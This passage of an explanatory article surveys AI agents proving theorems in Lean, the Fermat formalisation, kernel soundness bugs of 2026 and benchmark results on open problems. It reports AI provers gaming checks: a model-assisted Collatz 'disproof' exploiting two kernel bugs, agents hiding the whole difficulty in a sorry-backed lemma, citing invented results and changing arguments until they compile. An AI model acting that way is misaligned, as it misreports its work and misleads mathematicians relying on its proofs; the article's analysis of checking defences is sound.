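        if it compiles, has no sorry, and the target is unchanged:
            return sketch
    model adds a comment to sketch: lessons learned so far
```

The comment matters because each episode starts a new conversation with the model, using the edited file and its notes but not the earlier conversation. Several copies of the loop can run at once, and in the basic version they share nothing.

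A more elaborate version can send unfinished subgoals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. This version also keeps a shared collection of sketches. Lean can't measure which of two unfinished sketches is closer to a proof, so a cheaper language model compares them and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. New episodes tend to start from highly rated sketches. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that this version also stores AlphaProof's results in a shared cache, so the agents don't need to send it the same subgoal twice.

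In one run, an agent with AlphaProof worked on Erdős problem 125. Let A be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B the corresponding set in base 4. The question is whether the sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, have positive lower density, which roughly means that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N gets.

The agent guessed that the answer was no and wrote four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model described this lemma in its notes as "too monolithic" and added two smaller ones. The first was that some powers of 3 and 4 nearly coincide, and the second was about gaps in the sums near such powers. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all six.

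Gaps arise when a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, as with 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, and any sum that uses a larger member of either set is at least 243, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The full proof combines gaps at many scales to show that the lower density is zero.

The team used the elaborate agent for its main search, then tried the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems that the elaborate one had solved. The basic agent solved all nine. The elaborate agent cost between a fifth and half as much on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. Because the comparison covers only problems that the elaborate agent solved, it doesn't show how the basic agent would have done on the rest. Still, the language model seems to matter more than the agent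 built around it, since the basic agent solved none of the nine with smaller models.

Others have also chosen simple designs. The agent in *OEIS Open*, which works on conjectures about integer sequences, has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much time and money remain. It can try to prove or disprove each conjecture, usually with a limit of $50.

### How provers handle "for all"

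Provers handle universal statements with the same tactics people use. The simplest is `intro`, which fixes an arbitrary object. Hubert and colleagues give the example "for all P and Q, if P and Q, then Q and P" and prove it with `intro P Q h; simp [h]`. Here `intro` introduces two arbitrary statements, P and Q, and a proof h that both hold. The remaining goal, "Q and P", has no "for all", and `simp` proves it from h. The sketch of Huang's theorem also begins with `intro n hn S hS`, which fixes a dimension n, a set S of corners, and the assumptions about them.

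Many claims about whole numbers also need induction, and the prover must choose the induction hypothesis carefully. Suppose a function f obeys two rules:

- f(0, a) = a
- f(n + 1, a) = f(n, a + 1)

The claim is that f(n, a) = a + n for all n and a. If a prover fixes a and then uses induction on n, the hypothesis is that f(m, a) = a + m for that a only. But f(m + 1, a) equals f(m, a + 1), and the hypothesis does not cover a + 1, so the prover cannot apply it. The tactic `induction n generalizing a` gives a hypothesis that covers every a, so f(m, a + 1) = (a + 1) + m = a + (m + 1).

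Sometimes the claim itself is too weak for induction. Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. The induction hypothesis says that the sum of the first m is k² for some k. The next sum is k² + 2m + 1, but without knowing k, one can't show that this is a square. The stronger claim that the sum is exactly n² avoids this problem, because its hypothesis gives k = m. The theorem `odd_sum` from the first section proves the stronger claim, and the original then takes one line:

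```
theorem odd_sum_square (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ k, ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = k ^ 2 :=
  ⟨n, odd_sum n⟩
```

No tactic reliably finds the right stronger claim, so a language model has to guess it, and the guess may be false. An agent that tries to disprove its own lemmas can catch a false guess before putting much effort into proving it.

### Fifty lemmas

Suppose a proof needs fifty lemmas, and a model proves each one with probability 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it proves all fifty in one try each is

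$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077,$$

or 7.7%. Now suppose that Lean checks each attempt and the model gets up to three independent tries per lemma. It fails on a given lemma only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. The chance of proving all fifty becomes

$$(1 - 0.05^3)^{50} \approx 0.994,$$

or 99.4%. Extra tries are much less useful without a reliable checker, because someone has to work out which attempts are correct.

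Much larger proofs need only a few more tries per theorem. The Fermat proof below has 29,511 theorems. The chance of proving all of them would be only 2.5% with three tries each, but 99.1% with five.

These figures depend heavily on the tries being independent. If the model fails on 5% of lemmas because it lacks an idea they need, it will fail on them every time, and the chance of completing the proof stays at 7.7%. One very hard lemma can also make success unlikely. If 49 of the fifty lemmas have a 95% success rate per try but the last has only a 1% chance, three tries at each lemma give only about a 3% chance of finishing the proof.

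The calculation also assumes that the theorem has been split into suitable lemmas. Lean can't confirm this, and a lemma may be false or as hard to prove as the theorem itself. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their agent's best sketches for a sample of problems it had failed to solve. The agent had often put the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, with `sorry` as its proof. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. Other sketches relied on invented results presented as known.

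Finding the statements of crucial lemmas may be harder than proving them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" in his own work.

### Writing an ordinary proof first

Another approach is to find a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then translate it into Lean. This lets a model explore ideas without spelling out every detail. An early version, "Draft, Sketch, and Prove" (2022), used informal proofs to guide a formal prover. Current systems can translate whole research papers.

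Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in natural language, solved the main case of Erdős problem 1051, and mathematicians developed the result into a paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a separate system that translated the paper into 8,513 lines of Lean, with 111 lemmas and theorems. The system also translated a second paper, on three more Erdős problems. A commercial agent, Aristotle, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

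Translating an ordinary proof into Lean may expose a mistake in it. The statement must be translated too, and Lean can't check that the translation means the same as the original. On Prove2Me, a separate model is therefore given only the Lean statement and translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the result with the source. Even when the statement is translated correctly, the Lean proof may not follow the written argument.

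Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude developed many of its new results in Lean and in ordinary language at the same time. Claude seemed to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs, much as it might with a numerical simulation.

### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

Formalising a known proof is different from discovering a new one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, who was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was correct, wrote on Xena that, mathematically, Anthropic's formalisation "tells us essentially nothing". The formalisation is interesting because it shows how much a group of agents could translate in 11 days.

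Some early attempts at Fermat's theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A new run began on August 7, 2026, on a system based on Prove2Me, which was developed by a Columbia University group led by Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote no other mathematics or Lean. Dozens of Claude agents did the rest, compared with 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. The Claude agents used a general-purpose internal model and produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof.

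The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. A counterexample to Fermat's theorem would give an unusual elliptic curve (a kind of curve defined by a cubic equation). The argument shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form (a highly symmetric function) of a kind that does not exist. Mathlib lacked much of the necessary theory, so the agents had to build it. They also had to prove special cases of deep theorems by Barry Mazur, by Kenneth Ribet, and by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell. According to Buzzard, the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upward, and an earlier Lean project had covered the smaller odd primes.

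Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. Reusing earlier work also saved a lot of time. One step an agent had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an existing proof contained the hard part.

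The last open statement was proved on the evening of August 17. Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, assuming the statements that the proof imported, so the team recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as one Lean project. This confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside checking tools also accepted the proof.

The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard compiled it himself, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

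Claude estimated, in an assessment that Anthropic published with the log, that a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The code is also fragile. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs. Buzzard is continuing his own project, which aims to add reusable definitions to Mathlib and to explain the modern proof to human readers.

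### The falling cost of formalisation

Peter Scholze's Liquid Tensor Experiment, a well-known formalisation of recent mathematics, took a community of volunteers about eighteen months. Chen and colleagues compare several newer projects, all of which AI agents completed in 2026:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook on algebraic combinatorics | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |
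| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Paper on matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Textbook on linear optimisation | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The first project belonged to another group, and the other three used Prove2Me. Their costs are not directly comparable, because the $100,000 is an estimate based on metered use of a model, whereas the smaller amounts are the prices of monthly consumer subscriptions, which may not cover the cost of the computing. The Prove2Me projects also used newer models, and the books differ in difficulty. The 250-fold difference therefore doesn't measure how much Prove2Me reduced the cost of formalisation, but a few people with ordinary subscriptions can now formalise a textbook. Anthropic reports a similar experiment, in which agents on three personal plans took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently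 large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Competition problems have also become cheap to solve. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the service cost $0.17 per problem in model charges, including failed attempts. AlphaProof's best result on a subset of the same benchmark took 500 TPU-days per problem, which would cost about $26,000 at the price Tsoukalas and colleagues give for the same kind of chip.

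The work also requires less expertise. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, points out that people no longer need to write Lean themselves because AI can generate it. The cost of the largest projects is less clear. Buzzard received £1 million for five years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than that in its 11 days.

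## What a successful Lean check guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms that one formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. Readers usually want to know something slightly different: whether a theorem they have seen in ordinary mathematical language is true. In his November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask before drawing that conclusion, particularly when an AI system wrote the code:

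1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on an error in the kernel?

Buzzard thinks Lean code is good evidence that a paper is correct once someone has answered the four questions. He was replying to two extreme opinions, that a paper with Lean code is definitely correct and that a Lean check is weak evidence because Lean has had a soundness bug (an error that lets it accept a proof of something false) and AI systems exploit loopholes. For many of the papers OpenAI released in October, nobody had yet answered all four questions.

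### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a definition equivalent to this one:

```
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

It compiles, and at first glance it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and one can prove its negation in a line:

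```
example : ¬ FermatClaim :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Here `h` is a supposed proof of the statement. Applying it to x = y = z = 0 and k = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, and the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` proves the opposite. Adding the hypotheses that x, y and z are greater than 0 repairs the definition.

A mistake in a formal statement is more dangerous when it makes the statement too easy to prove than when it makes it false, because a false statement is usually noticed when nobody can prove it. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made a mistake of the first kind in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Roughly speaking, Karazoupis replaced the condition p + q = n with (p + q) − n = 0. Subtraction in ℕ never goes below 0 in Lean, so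 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the new condition for every even n from 6 upward.

Six kernels accepted the proof, which used no added axioms. The acceptance was correct, since the altered statement is true. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, only 6 equals 3 + 3. Testing a statement on a few small numbers, such as 20, is a quick way to catch this kind of error.

Other statements are much harder to inspect because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. According to Xena, one proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain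 the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

He considers Axiom's proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof excludes some mistakes better than others. If a definition accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved, whereas a definition that was too broad would make the theorem weaker than intended but possibly still provable.

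Confirming that Lean code states the intended theorem is easier for famous problems, because experts can agree on a formal statement before anyone claims a proof. Timothy Chow made this point in the forum discussion that Rute started about standards for Lean proofs. An average referee would find it much harder to confirm that Lean code matches a technical lemma in a new paper.

### Compiling the code

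Compiling someone else's Lean code requires a large enough computer and some protection in case the code is harmful. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat library, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a bigger machine.

He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, in case it did something harmful such as deleting his files. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* explains why this is sensible. Lean users can write their own tactics and even their own syntax, and the programs behind these run while Lean is processing a file and can do anything an ordinary program can. According to Lean's manual, building a malicious library can compromise the computer so badly that no later check on that computer means anything.

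Lean's elaborator, a large and complicated program, runs a proof's tactics and produces a fully explicit proof called a proof term. The kernel then works out which statement the proof term proves and compares it with the statement of the theorem. For example, if `h` proves "∀ n, P(n)", then `h 7` proves P(7), and the kernel would reject it if the theorem stated P(8).

*Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel keeps a table of every definition, axiom and theorem it has accepted, and checks each new one against the table. It cannot check whether a definition means what its name suggests, or whether an axiom is true.

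A file can also compile without errors and still not contain a proof. Wang Jingting noticed in April 2025 that some of the proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper were not real proofs. In the version of Lean that DeepSeek used, a tactic called `apply?` sometimes failed, closed the goal with a hidden `sorry` and gave no warning. Listing the axioms that each proof depended on would have exposed the `sorry`.

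Niels Voss included that case in a history of such problems that he posted in the discussion Rute started. In an earlier case, from 2023, Jannis Limperg wrote a program that inserted a false theorem into Lean without leaving a trace in the list of axioms. Lean also has a debugging option that turns the kernel off. The usual defence is to recheck the finished proof terms with a kernel, without rerunning the tactics.

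### Checking that it is the right theorem

The third question is necessary because a file can use familiar names for unfamiliar things. Here is a small example:

```
import Mathlib

def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := p % 2 = 1

theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) := by
  intro n
  exact ⟨2 * n + 1, by omega, by unfold IsPrime; omega,
    by unfold IsPrime; omega⟩
```

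The second line of code defines `IsPrime p` to mean that p is odd, so the theorem means only that infinitely many pairs of odd numbers differ by 2. It looks like the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The misleading definition is easy to see in three lines of code, but in a library of several million lines it could be in another file.

Extra axioms can also make a result look stronger than it is. The manual for Lean counts seven standard axioms, but ordinary mathematics needs at most three:

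- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets one treat different objects as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member of any type that has one.

The rest include `sorryAx` and axioms for trusting the results of compiled programs.

A tool called `comparator` tests for altered definitions and extra axioms together. As Lean's *Comparator* documentation explains, someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` as its proof. The person or company claiming a proof supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. The tool then takes these steps:

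1. It builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It checks that every definition used in the statement, directly or through other definitions, is the same in both exports.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three above.
4. It passes the exported solution to the kernel, and if the user wishes, to a second, independent kernel.

If the challenge file for twin primes used Mathlib's definition of a prime, the solution above would fail at step 2.

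The export matters because it contains definitions and proof terms for a kernel to read, but none of the programs that ran while Lean was building the files. Malicious code can still put a bad proof term into the export, but that code isn't running when the kernel checks the term. Building the solution outside the sandbox first gives its code a chance to rewrite the challenge file.

The tool is less reliable when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge leaves a blank X and requires a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver could define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the equivalence trivial. Lean's guidance is therefore to have a person or another program review every such answer.

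These precautions matter even when nobody, including the model, is trying to cheat. AI provers learn by getting proofs past a checker, so they could learn to use a loophole. De Moura, the creator of Lean, writes in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut".

### The errors of 2026

In the summer of 2026, researchers found several ways to make Lean accept false statements. The best-known case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof that was produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry`, and was accepted by Lean.

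The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug. Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members, and the definition may use the new type inside another type. For example, a tree may contain a list of smaller trees. For some of these definitions, the kernel failed to check part of what it received, which made it possible to prove any statement.

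Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it in version 4.32.2. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug could get past `comparator`.

The disproof in Kumar's repository also passed a second kernel, a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel by Chris Bailey. That version did not have the first kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one that its developers had already fixed, and the disproof used both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but de Moura reports that he could not rule out that the model had seen the earlier report about nanoda.

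Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug that summer with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and a release on July 22 fixed it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The August 10 release notes (Lean, 2026) list five soundness bugs and a possible sixth. Two of the five could get past `comparator` unless the user had turned on another kernel.

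In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a different bug, which was outside the kernel. Some claims are easiest to settle by running a program. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the program, runs it, and adds an axiom asserting that the answer is right. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that for certain extreme inputs, one of Lean's text-handling functions gave different results when compiled than its logical definition required. This contradiction let the company "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks in the editor.

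The company found the bug while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. It was present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and corrected the remaining mismatch five days after the report. On the old versions, `#print axioms` listed the extra axiom, so a careful reader could have seen the problem. `comparator` would also have rejected the proof under its usual settings because of that axiom.

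Neither de Moura nor Trail of Bits names a genuine theorem whose proof depended on these bugs. The proof in Anthropic's Fermat library uses only the three standard axioms, so the `native_decide` bug cannot have affected it. Mathematicians writing ordinary proofs were unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident, because doing so required bypassing the elaborator and sending a definition directly to the kernel. An AI system with free use of Lean's programming features could do that, so the bug was more serious for machine-generated proofs.

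Some people suggested restricting those features. De Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel itself has to reject bad input, whatever its source.

### Independent kernels and proofs of soundness

The Collatz episode raised doubts about whether a second kernel is much help. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that had got through a proof assistant's own kernel. He thinks Lean puts too much in its kernel. Paulson prefers an older design by Robin Milner, in which a program can create a theorem only by applying the basic rules of logic, so there is no need to store a complete proof. He compares keeping proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too.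 (He also points out that Isabelle, a proof assistant of the kind he favours, has had soundness bugs.)

His objection is weaker now. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional bugs from the search with OpenAI. People had gone looking for these bugs, so nanoda had not yet stopped a false proof that someone was relying on. But the results show that a kernel with separate code can catch real errors in the official one. Even the Collatz disproof needed two unrelated bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

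A kernel written in another programming language may still not be independent of the official one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to the official Lean 4 kernel, written in Lean. The new kernel could check all of Mathlib, though it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official one. But its handling of new types followed the official code closely, and it also had the Collatz bug.

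Carneiro also had the more ambitious aim of proving the kernel correct. He had proved parts of it correct in 2024, but the proof did not yet cover the part with the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have revealed the bug.

In October 2026, two kernels with such proofs became part of Lean, as de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced. This table lists the main options:

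| Kernel | Language | Proof about the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | None |
| nanoda | Rust | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Unfinished |
| con-leche | Lean | It cannot accept a contradiction, if set theory is consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | It follows con-leche's checking algorithm |

Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche and a proof that everything it accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. Joachim Breitner, of the organisation that develops Lean, closely supervised the work. A contradiction is never true, so con-leche can't accept one. It checks all of Mathlib, which takes about 100 seconds with eight threads, so Mathlib's theorems do not depend on any bug peculiar to the official kernel.

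The proof covers con-leche's Lean source code, but a compiler must turn that code into a program, and the compiler may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. This version, con-ron, is compiled with a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all of these kernels on a project.

### What one still has to trust

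The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of Lean's strength cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's logic is a form of type theory, which prevents paradoxes by giving every object a type. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translated ordinary set theory into a type theory close to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation needs extra axioms for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have studied these axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

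Relying on con-leche is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have made it accept a flawed proof. Checking the proof with nanoda as well would reduce that risk. Every check also relies on the computer's hardware and operating system, and on the program that exports the proof. Errors in these are less of a concern when many people repeat the check on different machines, as dozens did for the Riemann hypothesis.

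Checking a proof with more kernels cannot settle the first of Buzzard's questions. All six kernels accepted Karazoupis's false Goldbach. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions. A successful check also does not show that an accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles.

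De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. One proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only the parts of a project that have changed.

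## Success rates on open problems

Measuring how often AI systems solve open problems requires fixing a list of problems in advance and counting the failures as well as the successes. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this in May 2026 with two lists, in what they describe as the first large-scale test of formal proof search on open problems.

### Nine Erdős statements out of 353

Thomas Bloom's online catalogue lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Formal Conjectures, a public collection, contained Lean versions of some of them, 353 statements in all, and the team ran its most elaborate agent on every one. The agent stopped working on any statement it had not solved within 3,000 episodes, each a separate conversation with the language model. It solved nine statements (2.5%), and experts on the team then checked that these matched the original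 problems.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom co-wrote, points out that the nine are statements from seven problems and that only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved. The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and proved only a variant of problem 138. The answer to one part of problem 741 depends on what "density" means, and that part is still open under one reading.

Most of the nine concern sets of whole numbers, and the proofs combine known techniques in new ways. Five are existence statements, which the agent proved by constructing an infinite set with the required property. One of these, from 1970, concerns sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The numbers 4, 5 and 6 form such a set, but adding 7 breaks the rule because 4 divides 5 + 7. The difficulty is keeping such a set fairly dense, with at least some fixed multiple of √N members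 up to N.

The agent built the set from widely separated blocks, each between some number P and 1.1P. Suppose a, b and c are in the same block and a is the smallest. Then b + c is more than 2a but at most 2.2P, which is less than 3a, so a cannot divide b + c. For sums that involve different blocks, the proof uses the Chinese remainder theorem and sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers.

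Tsoukalas and colleagues say their agents succeeded mainly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation. Mathlib covers these subjects well, and problems in them often split into manageable pieces. The agents failed on most Erdős problems and on problems that need a lot of new theory.

Each success cost a few hundred dollars in model use, not counting the 344 failures. The team acknowledges that finding the tractable problems was also a significant expense.

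The basic agent later solved the same nine, but the team gave it 100 independent attempts at each statement.

### Conjectures about integer sequences

The second list came from the OEIS, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database that also records conjectures about its sequences. The team started with 2,649 open conjectures and had the model Gemini choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. The team dropped eight of these for technical reasons. Gemini also translated the conjectures into Lean. Before the agent could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that each translated definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence.

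The agent proved 44 of the 492, or 9%, and a manual review found all 44 correctly stated and previously unproven. (The public repository contains only 38 of the proofs.)

These problems were probably easier than the Erdős ones. According to *OEIS Open*, Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific conjecturer, proposed 37% of them, and 47% have database entries with no links or references. Many may have been open mainly because nobody had tried hard to prove them.

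*OEIS Open* repeated the test in August with general models and a simple agent. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the same 492 conjectures, or 30%, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Its successful attempts cost $10 on average, about the same as Google DeepMind's estimate for its own agent's successes. The models were two or three months newer than the one in DeepMind's agent, so the improvement doesn't show that the simple agent was a better design.

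The best model solved 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures, with a spending limit of $200 per conjecture. Spending ten times as much raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off. But nobody had checked all the Lean statements against the original conjectures. A mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

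### A list chosen for importance

*FrontierMath Erdős*, from September, is a much harder test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in his catalogue, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, but that result didn't count because it cost $405.

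The two successes cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution including failures. The latter is more useful for anyone planning to attack a list of open problems, and Tsoukalas and colleagues report no such figure alongside their "few hundred dollars."

Bloom and his co-author, Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI, then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. These raised the number of conjectures solved to five of the 68, and total spending across all attempts exceeded $220,000. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved two others in only one attempt out of three. A single failure is therefore weaker evidence than repeated failure that a problem is beyond a model. Astra made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any.

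Epoch AI notes that requiring proofs in Lean adds difficulty. A model might find a correct argument and still fail because Mathlib lacks a standard result that the argument needs. The scores may therefore understate the models' mathematical ability.

### Lemmas from unpublished research

First Proof is a test with much smaller problems. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and gave the public a week to answer them with AI. They had already proved the answers, in at most five pages each, but kept the proofs off the internet. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* describes the proofs as lemmas, none of them "earth-shattering".

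Before the release, the organisers tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but The Sociable reports that only two were correct. OpenAI entered a newer model and believed at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had initially thought the proof for problem 2 was correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other analysis.

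Together, the entrants solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard FAS. There was no formal grading, and some proofs were nearly impossible to check. In some cases, it was also hard to tell how much the mathematicians running the models had helped.

The organisers fixed most of this in the next round. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help after the start. The problems had proofs of at most eight pages, and several leading models had failed to solve any of them in preliminary tests of up to 30 minutes. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced which. (One system failed to answer one problem because of a technical fault.)

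For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with six or seven problems. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone on all ten cost $117. Two academic teams' more elaborate systems, built on the same model, cost $3,186 and $4,799.

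The time people took to solve a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, took its three authors four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. Problem 4, in geometry, took Larry Guth about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

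Referees often found that the systems proved the routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest ones. Sometimes a solution called the key step standard, or cited a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On problem 1, one system wrote a proof of the wrong answer. Lean would have rejected proofs with gaps like these, but many of the problems would have been hard to state in it.

Seven of ten lemmas were solved in First Proof, compared with two of 68 whole problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. These results are the closest we have to a direct comparison of lemmas with whole problems. Three of the four First Proof systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 solved none of the 68 Erdős problems. The comparison is rough because the models weren't identical, the First Proof total combines four systems, and only *FrontierMath Erdős* required Lean. Still, those differences alone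 can't easily explain such a large gap.

The First Proof problems had two other advantages. The organisers knew that each had a short proof, whereas an open conjecture might need hundreds of pages, and mathematicians had already decided which lemmas were worth proving. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't measure whether AI can find interesting conjectures or useful definitions. They consider this at least as important as proving theorems.

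### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On October 6, OpenAI released the results of a much larger run by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model.

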